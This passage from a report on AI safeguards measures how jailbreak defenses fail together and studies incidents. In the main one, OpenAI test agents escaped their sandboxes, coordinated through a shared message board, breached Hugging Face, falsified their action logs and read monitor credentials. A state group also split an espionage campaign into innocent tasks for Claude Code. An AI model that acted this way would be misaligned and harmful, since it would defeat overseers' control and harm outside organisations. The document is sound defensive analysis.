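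#### The same harmful requests

For requests, the correlation is 1 if attacks succeed on exactly the same requests against both safeguards, and 0 if the successes are unrelated. Two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. The fifteen pairs without the guard model ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, and none was clearly above 0.62, so these correlations are not clear evidence of a large shared weakness.

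The safeguards' failures were correlated mainly because some harmful requests get through more easily than others, regardless of the safeguard. Controlling for this removed 71% of the correlation. Independent failures would give a correlation near 0, so the safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment could not show that any two of them shared a weakness beyond the difficulty of the requests. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations of 0.11 or less, largely because the guard model blocked nearly everything, leaving few failures to compare.

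#### The same wording

The researchers next tested all seven safeguards on the same 800 attack wordings. Four of them each blocked at most 30 and otherwise passed on the model's own answer. Because these four blocked so few attacks, they missed almost exactly the same ones. The guard model blocked 786.

A high block rate can also overstate how much a safeguard helps. When the researchers repeated the test on Llama 2, an older model with stronger safety training, one probe blocked 514 of 800 wordings. Yet the model's pattern of failures was nearly the same with the probe as without it, because most of the blocked attacks would have failed anyway. The researchers could tell only because they had also run the wordings with no safeguard.

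#### The assembled system

A deployer who has tested each safeguard separately might predict that an attack will get past all of them only on the requests where it got past each one alone. This prediction already allows for overlap between them, but it was too optimistic:

| Safeguards and model | No safeguards | Best single safeguard | Predicted for the whole | Measured for the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
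| All seven, Vicuna | 74% | 3.0% | 1.7% | 2.3% |
| Six, without the guard model, Vicuna | 74% | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| Six, without the guard model, Llama 2 | 15% | 5.3% | 1.3% | 6.3% |

The figures are attack success rates. For all seven safeguards, the differences are too small to be meaningful. For the six on Vicuna, the full set improved on the best single safeguard by about 7 percentage points, compared with the 17 expected from the separate tests. Multiplying the six separate rates, which assumes the safeguards fail independently, gives an expected success rate of about 14%, a quarter of the actual rate. The researchers also tested four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

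Combining the safeguards also increased refusals of harmless requests. Together, the seven safeguards refused 83 of 100 harmless requests, including 23 that none of them refused separately. The unprotected model refused 8. Some safeguards change what the model reads or writes, so later safeguards receive different input than they did when tested alone. The full system also refused 398 of another 400 harmless requests, which were chosen because models tend to refuse them.

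#### A different attacker

The safeguards' performance depended on the attacker. Only 3% of the first automated attacker's attacks got past the guard model, so it seemed to be the only safeguard worth keeping. The second attacker, a language model that rewrote its requests after reading the replies, made about a thirtieth as many attempts and succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time. It did much worse than the first attacker against the other six safeguards. A measured overlap therefore applies only to the set of safeguards, the protected model and the kind of attacker tested.

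These results come from two small, old models and single requests, so the percentages may not carry over to current systems. An automated grader labeled each attack a success or a failure. One of the researchers checked a sample dominated by hard cases and counted more successes than the grader. Replacing the grader's labels with the researcher's did not change the conclusion about pairs. The method also works poorly for strong safeguards, because it can measure joint failures only when both safeguards in a pair sometimes fail.

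### Testing a proposed pair of checkers

A firm that wants two checkers to examine its payments can estimate their overlap as follows:

1. Collect attacks of several kinds that succeed when both checkers are switched off.
2. Run every attack past each checker, using exactly the same input and the thresholds that the firm will use in practice.
3. Record the share that A misses (a), the share that B misses (b), and the share that both miss (j).
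4. Compare j with ab, the joint miss rate that independence predicts.
5. Assemble the pair, then test it against an attacker who can adapt and against harmless payments.
6. Repeat the test whenever either model changes.

Suppose the firm tries 400 attacks. Checker A misses 40 (10%) and checker B misses 60 (15%). If their misses were independent, we would expect 6 attacks (1.5%) to get past both checkers, but 24 (6%) do, so the ratio j/ab is 4. By the formula that Nogueira and colleagues use, the count would usually differ from 6 by only about two through chance alone, so 24 is strong evidence that the checkers share a weakness.

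B may still be worth having, because it catches 16 of the 40 attacks that A misses and so reduces the miss rate from 10% to 6%. But the firm shouldn't plan for 1.5%. A ratio of 1 is also not enough by itself, since two independent checkers that each miss half of all attacks have that ratio and together miss a quarter of them.

The firm should also calculate the ratio separately for each kind of attack. A mixture of easy and hard attacks raises the overall ratio, as the theory of coincident failure predicts, and an attacker will look for the kind on which the pair does worst. Calculating separate ratios requires a large test, because with 40 attacks of one kind, a pair that jointly misses 6% would show no joint misses about 8% of the time.

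Ghanem adapts the ratio to a model that produces work and a model that reviews it. The firm measures how often the reviewer misses the invoice agent's errors and how often it misses errors from other sources, such as ones staff planted. If the reviewer misses 30% of the agent's errors and 10% of the planted ones, the ratio is 3. A reviewer built on the same model as the agent might have a high ratio even if it does well on a general test of fraud detection.

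Having different suppliers is weak evidence that two models fail independently, because companies train on overlapping public data and sometimes build on the same earlier models. An update can also make two checkers more similar. The firm should therefore rerun its stored attacks after each update, along with some new ones, and have a person approve large payments until it has the results.

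## Incidents and attack records from deployed systems

A firm can test its monitors against real attacks only if someone has recorded them. One of the fullest records covers a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later published a technical report with a timeline of its own alerts and decisions. The agents were working on ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well models find and exploit security flaws. Each agent ran in its own sandbox with no direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

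### Who knew what at OpenAI and Hugging Face

The sandboxes shared one service, Artifactory, which supplied the agents with software packages. On May 12, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note there asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using a credential that OpenAI had given to all of them. By May 26, agents had also used Artifactory to reach the internet, partly with information from the notes.

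Several groups of people then each saw part of what was happening:

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | One team inside OpenAI | An agent was using the message board, and agents had reached the internet against the rules | The agents kept their access |
| June 27 | OpenAI's on-call responders | Agents in an evaluation were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network | Advised that the evaluation did not have to stop |
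| July 5 | OpenAI's incident responders | Somebody had gained administrator control of Artifactory | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed the known flaws; evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 5 and 6 | The leaders of incident response | The compromise, but not the message board or its significance | Did not treat it as a case of agents working together |
| July 16 | Hugging Face | An intruder had entered its systems | Disclosed the intrusion |
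| July 17 | OpenAI, as a Hugging Face customer | Hugging Face had had an intrusion | Asked whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | OpenAI's security staff | Accounts connected with Artifactory were behaving oddly | Began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours after the alert |
| July 20 | Both companies | They held some of the same stolen credentials | Connected their investigations |

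Agents were back on the internet early on July 8, less than two days after OpenAI brought a rebuilt Artifactory online, because they had found a different flaw in it. On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them to a new message board. From July 11 to 13, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from July 9 to 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

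METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and 13, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that others could learn from. One agent became a coordinator and gave out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

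The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual agents. The records were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read them. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. METR did not examine how OpenAI investigated the incident, so the account of who knew what is based on OpenAI's own report.

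OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations through traces the agents left. OpenAI had preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents used, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials in those files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after discovering the intrusion itself. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's Artifactory. Each company had evidence that the other needed, and they could match it without understanding the agents' messages.

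The match came too late to protect Hugging Face, since the intrusion there had ended a week earlier. It also depended partly on luck, because the July 19 alert concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems that had played no part in the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken longer to look for a connection.

### Divided knowledge and misjudged alerts

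OpenAI's sandboxes resembled the set-up in which ten agents had separate machines but shared one password. Barriers around each agent did little to contain them once they could communicate and act through a shared service. One agent could share a discovery with hundreds of others through the board, but observations by one group of OpenAI staff did not reach everyone who needed them.

This is good evidence that divided knowledge delays a response, but weaker evidence that sharing the knowledge would have prevented the attack. On June 27, the responders knew about the message board and the route through the network but still advised that the evaluation could continue. If they had also heard about the May sighting, they would have learned that agents had been communicating for weeks and had broken the rule against internet access. That might have changed their minds, or they might have explained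 it away too. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* similarly separates the signs that OpenAI missed from those it saw and failed to act on.

The attackers were also OpenAI's own agents, which the company had placed inside its network, given a shared credential and asked to hack something. A responder who sees hacking during a hacking test can assume it is part of the test. The same activity by an unknown outsider would probably have caused more alarm, and an outsider would have had to find a way in first. The incident therefore provides little evidence about how often a human attacker could defeat a company's agents one at a time.

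Many of the agents' actions were plainly dangerous by themselves, such as using other people's credentials or taking administrator control, so the incident was not mainly a split attack either. A local monitor could have recognised these actions without reading anyone else's records. OpenAI needed someone to act on the first alarm and tell the others more than it needed a system for combining weak signals.

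The incident also shows that a repair can leave part of a compromise in place. OpenAI had trained its research model while agents had the first message board and internet access through Artifactory. Rebuilding Artifactory removed the old board but didn't change the model, and agents running on that model soon made a new board. Then on July 19, agents running on a different model found key material and code that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. To recover fully, OpenAI would have had to deal with the model, the service, and the leftover key material and code together.

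Some agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions because they wrongly believed that an automated grader would check how they reached their answers. METR found successful but small-scale falsification in about 7% of the records it examined. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately received. METR's finding is still a reason to collect evidence where the agents cannot alter it.

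### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's remedies address both the missing connections and the poor decisions. It plans to give all its research environments the same basic monitoring of accounts, networks and administrative changes, with additional sensors on individual machines. Riskier agents must run in stronger sandboxes, with separate network controls at the sandbox and at the surrounding cluster of machines. OpenAI wants these controls to overlap and be independent, but the probability models show that separate controls can still fail on the same attack.

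The company is also centralising its incident response. Its new protocol will list the behaviours staff must escalate, including unauthorised communication between agents, and specify who can pause the work. On June 27, somebody had to make a case for stopping the evaluation. Under the new protocol, staff on call are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

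OpenAI's customers can use a review model that checks an agent's riskier actions before they happen. In OpenAI's preliminary tests on records from the incident, this model "would have flagged most of the dangerous actions" in each record tested. The company also claims that its newer monitor, which reads the agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

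Both claims are plausible, since many of the actions were blatant, but OpenAI tested its own systems on an attack that it already understood. It gives no false-positive rate for either, and that rate matters a great deal in an evaluation where hacking is the assigned task. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of 20,000 agents, staff would have 200 false alerts to examine, which would take 100 hours at 30 minutes each. OpenAI also reports that its production filters would have flagged high-risk answers in ExploitGym as unsafe, so they would flag some of the work the agents were supposed to do. Alerts are also useful only if somebody acts on them, as the events of June 27 showed.

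An episode on September 20 was a small test of the new arrangements. According to a lawsuit California filed in November, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. IBTimes UK reports that the state alleges OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours, until human reviewers stepped in. No court has tested the allegation. If it is correct, OpenAI had become much faster at detection but still took far longer than 30 minutes to decide to stop the run.

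ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has since signed agreements with four evaluators, who may receive access to models, source code and monitoring systems. One of METR's two assessments will cover the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An outside assessment like this could establish how often the monitors raise false alarms, which OpenAI's retrospective tests do not show.

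### An espionage campaign divided into small tasks

The Claude Code campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is closer to a true split attack. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a small number. Anthropic estimates that Claude Code did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in mainly for a few important decisions.

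The attackers divided the operation into innocent-looking tasks and told the model that it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it mapped the campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations.

Anthropic was better placed than any of the targets to see the campaign as a whole, because the sessions all ran on its own service. An investigator who had found one suspicious session could look for others with the same account, target or method. Each target saw only the traffic reaching its own network and had no way to know that an AI service was directing similar traffic at about thirty organisations.

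Anthropic connected most of the evidence after the first detection, when some break-ins had already succeeded, so the case doesn't show that shared monitoring would have stopped the campaign. It also can't show how many other campaigns never looked suspicious enough to trigger an investigation like this one. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes invented credentials or exaggerated its findings, which slowed the attackers because they had to check its results, but a better model may not make these errors.

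### One service and hundreds of customers

The victims of a chain of thefts in August 2025 were all customers of Drift, an AI chat service owned by the software company Salesloft. Companies used Drift to talk to visitors on their websites, and many connected it to the Salesforce accounts where they kept their customer records. For each connection, Drift stored an access token, a credential that lets one program act in another without a password.

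An intruder obtained these tokens and used them to copy data from one customer's Salesforce account after another. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which investigated the thefts, dates them from August 8 to at least August 18 and counted more than 700 possibly affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on August 20. One customer, the internet company Cloudflare, reported that the intruder was in its Salesforce records until August 17 and that the vendors notified it on August 23.

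A customer checking its own logs would have seen a trusted application reading records it had permission to read. Salesloft and Salesforce were better placed to notice the same application behaving strangely across hundreds of customers. If the intruder had stolen data from 700 customers at an even pace over eleven days, revoking every token at the end of the third day would have protected about 500 of them. The real pace was surely less even, but the example shows why one early warning can be more useful than careful monitoring by hundreds of separate customers.

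This is a fairly pure example of a sequential attack, but it offers little evidence about language models, because the intruder did not need to deceive the chatbot. An ordinary program holding the same tokens would have created the same danger. One company's stored credentials were a weakness shared by all its customers, however well they had secured their own systems.

The review that OpenAI began after the Hugging Face incident found a similar pattern with OpenAI's own agents. Prokerala's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations and was examining about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI describes some cases as unintended internet use or as restrictions it now considers inadequate, so the agents did not necessarily break into every organisation notified. The company still regards Hugging Face as the most severe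 case it has found.

One of these organisations runs an Australian government portal for health statistics. An OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files there in June, before the intrusion at Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore's call for AI incident transparency* reports that OpenAI found the breach in August and told the Australian government on September 10 by emailing a public mailbox. If OpenAI had found it in June, its staff would have had another sign that agents were leaving their sandboxes, before the on-call decision or soon after it.

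### How often defenders face the same attacker

Warnings between organisations are useful only if the same attackers, or at least the same methods, target more than one of them. Few public measurements of this overlap exist for AI services, but researchers have measured it for ordinary computer networks.

*Collaborating Against Common Enemies* (Katti, Krishnamurthy and Katabi, 2005) compared alerts from 1,700 intrusion detectors on different networks. About 20% of the attacking internet addresses had attacked more than one network, and these addresses accounted for over 40% of the alerts. A shared record could therefore have linked a substantial part of the activity. But warnings from other networks would not have helped against the remaining addresses, which appeared at only one network in the data.

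Attacks from one address often reached different networks within a few minutes of each other, so a list that defenders exchange once a day would arrive after most of the damage. The networks fell into small groups, typically of four to six, whose members saw many of the same attackers. Networks in different groups had almost none in common. Exchanging alerts within these groups was therefore nearly as useful as exchanging them with everyone, and required far less data.

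This suggests that an AI company might look for a few partners with similar attackers before building an exchange for the whole industry. A coding service may learn more from another coding service than from a company that makes chatbots for children. However, the figures are old, and they count internet addresses, which don't reliably show who is behind them.

In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues (2019) compared 55 commercial and public lists of known threats, most of them lists of suspicious internet addresses. They found that the lists overlapped very little and that bigger lists were not necessarily better.

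Little overlap might seem to be a reason to combine more lists, because each one adds entries that the others lack. It can also be a sign that all of them together miss most of what is there. Suppose two lists each contain 1,000 addresses drawn independently from the same population of attackers, and have 10 addresses in common. The second list has found 1% of the addresses on the first, so it has probably found about 1% of the whole population. This gives an estimate of

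1,000 × 1,000 / 10 = 100,000

attackers, of which the two lists together contain only 1,990. Biologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Real threat lists don't meet its assumptions, because one may record spam and another password guessing, and then they would overlap little even if each were complete. A firm should find out why two lists differ before it treats them as complementary.

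### What AI companies share

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about rivals who copy their models by collecting large numbers of answers, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* (April 2026). They do this through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. The exchange is meant to detect such campaigns and identify who is behind them, which makes it the arrangement closest to shared monitoring across companies. People familiar with it told reporters that it remained limited because the companies were unsure what competition law let them share. OpenAI confirmed its part in the exchange, and the others declined to comment.

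In early August, after the Hugging Face incident, a group associated with the chip maker Nvidia proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange for information about threats from and to agents, according to *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026). Later that month, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed an open letter warning that defenders might have only months to prepare for attacks that use advanced AI. The letter asks organisations to "share threat intelligence and tested playbooks", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. Telecompaper's *OpenAI signs up 130+ partners for call for action on AI security* reports that more than 130 companies joined the appeal. The letter also proposes measuring progress by how many organisations have protection and how fast they contain attacks,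 but it does not create a channel for passing warnings between companies' monitoring systems.

The US government has set up Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models discover. It checks reports, removes duplicates and helps get fixes to the companies that need them, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are also working on a standards body, expected in late 2026 or early 2027 according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) compares it to the industry organisation that oversees American stockbrokers.

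In November, the Frontier Model Forum published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of task it works on, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then. A common scale would help staff who have to decide quickly how seriously to take a warning, because one company may rate a jailbreak "critical" when another would rate it "medium".

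Most of these arrangements cover known dangers, such as a flaw, a jailbreak or a method of attack. Sharing these can stop an attacker from using one method on ten companies in turn, but when an attack is split across companies, none of them has a finding to report. The exchange on model copying may come closest to catching a split attack, but it looks for campaigns with large volumes of requests, and a split attack may need only three requests.

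### Obstacles to a common record

#### Privacy

Requests to an AI service can contain medical questions, business plans and source code, and few customers would expect their provider to pass these on to its competitors. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects some defensive monitoring that could otherwise break wiretapping rules. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* reported in November that the act was due to expire in December 2026. If it lapses, companies will have to decide whether sharing is worth the legal risk.

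Companies can reduce the exposure by using private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find out which payment cards appear on both their lists of suspects without revealing the rest of either list. This lets them link a suspect's activity across both companies without exposing anyone's requests. But the method finds only exact matches, so it fails if the attacker pays with a different card at each company, and it works only if both companies already suspected something.

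#### Competition law

Competing companies are not allowed to agree on prices or output, and regulators watch what they tell each other. In 2014, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed exchanges of technical information about computer threats were unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes the statement as a useful model for AI companies. The statement covers information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, not prices, output, costs, customers or strategic plans.

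Current and former officials mostly see no need for a special exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it could protect the leading companies from newcomers. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that the law doesn't prohibit genuine cooperation on safety. Stanley Woodward, who oversees that division, has offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern.

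Agreements to slow AI development are harder to defend, because they restrict what the companies produce. At least one private lawsuit accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow progress, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). Official guidance does not prevent private lawsuits, though courts may find it persuasive. It is therefore safer for a company to share attack records separately from any discussion of when to release models.

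Even an exchange limited to security could become difficult. A description of a jailbreak is clearly technical information, but linking one person's accounts at two companies requires customer information, which the 2014 statement treats as competitively sensitive. Companies may therefore have the least guidance on the kind of sharing that would help most against split attacks. An independent body that did the matching and returned only the confirmed links might reduce this problem.

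#### False reports

A shared list of flagged customers can also spread mistakes. Suppose five companies serve the same million customers, and each wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 1,000 people. If each company acts only on its own flags, the people it wrongly flags lose access only to its service. If every company blocks anyone whom another has flagged, and the errors are independent, nearly 5,000 people lose access to all five services. Requiring reports from two companies reduces this to about 10 people, but it also lets through every attacker whom only one company has noticed. Errors are seldom independent, however, and several companies might flag the same security researchers for the same innocent reason.

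An intruder could also file false reports to bury a real warning or to make companies block a rival's customers. A company that receives a report needs to know who sent it and what evidence supports it, so that the company can respond in proportion, for example by watching an account more closely before blocking it.

Checking a suspected incident takes time, and a late warning may be useless. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told The Straits Times that some governments want a thorough analysis before they hear of an incident, while others want to know immediately. OpenAI notifies an organisation once it is confident that something has happened, but it has not committed to a deadline. A two-stage report could serve both kinds of government. The first message would warn that something may have happened and list the records to preserve, and the second would confirm or withdraw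 that warning.

#### The value of the store to an attacker

A collection of evidence from many companies is a valuable target for attackers because it could reveal what the monitors look for, which attacks they have noticed and what customers have been asking. If it also holds passwords or keys, attackers can use them to get into the systems the collection is meant to protect.

On July 19, OpenAI's agents got into a central store and read 956 secrets, including credentials for the sensors of the company's own security monitoring tool. The tool had raised an alert more than two and a half hours earlier, but responders had not yet begun to stop the evaluation. An intruder with access to a monitor's sensors may be able to keep it from detecting activity or learn what it can detect, though OpenAI doesn't report that the agents did either.

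Keeping fewer records and deleting them sooner limits what a break-in can expose, but it also makes investigation harder. In August, OpenAI found the June breach in Australia by going back through old records, which it could not have done if it had deleted them after a month. A company can instead keep the raw records in separate places, under separate keys, and put only short descriptions of suspicious events in the common store. Investigators would then need permission to open the full records, which would slow them down a little, but one break-in would no longer expose everything.

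### The missing cases

All these incidents became public because somebody noticed them and chose, or was forced, to disclose them. CNA reports that in the months after the Hugging Face incident, AI companies disclosed a series of other escapes by agents, often weeks or months late and sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 losses of control but had made 27 public, which would mean the public knew of at most a third. The alleged losses of control were not necessarily successful attacks, and the allegation remains unproven.

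Split attacks are probably missing from incident records most often, because they can be hard to notice. The agents at OpenAI overloaded Artifactory, created administrator accounts and set off alarms. A careful attacker who sent three ordinary requests from three accounts would have left no such signs.

Selective reporting also hides attacks that monitors stopped. If a monitor compares two accounts, finds the beginning of an attack and closes both, the company has little reason to publish a report. Nobody can therefore calculate from the known incidents how often attacks succeed against separate monitors and against joined ones. That would require counting failed attacks too, and comparing firms that face similar attackers.

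A company can estimate how many incidents it has missed in its own logs by having two teams search them separately. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 15, and 10 are the same. The capture-recapture formula, also used to estimate the number of fish in a lake, gives a total of 20 × 15 / 10 = 30 incidents. The teams have found 25 different ones, so about 5 remain. If both teams tend to overlook the same well-hidden incidents, as teams with similar methods would, the true number is higher. The estimate also covers only incidents that left a trace in those logs, and a task divided between several companies may have left most of its traces elsewhere.
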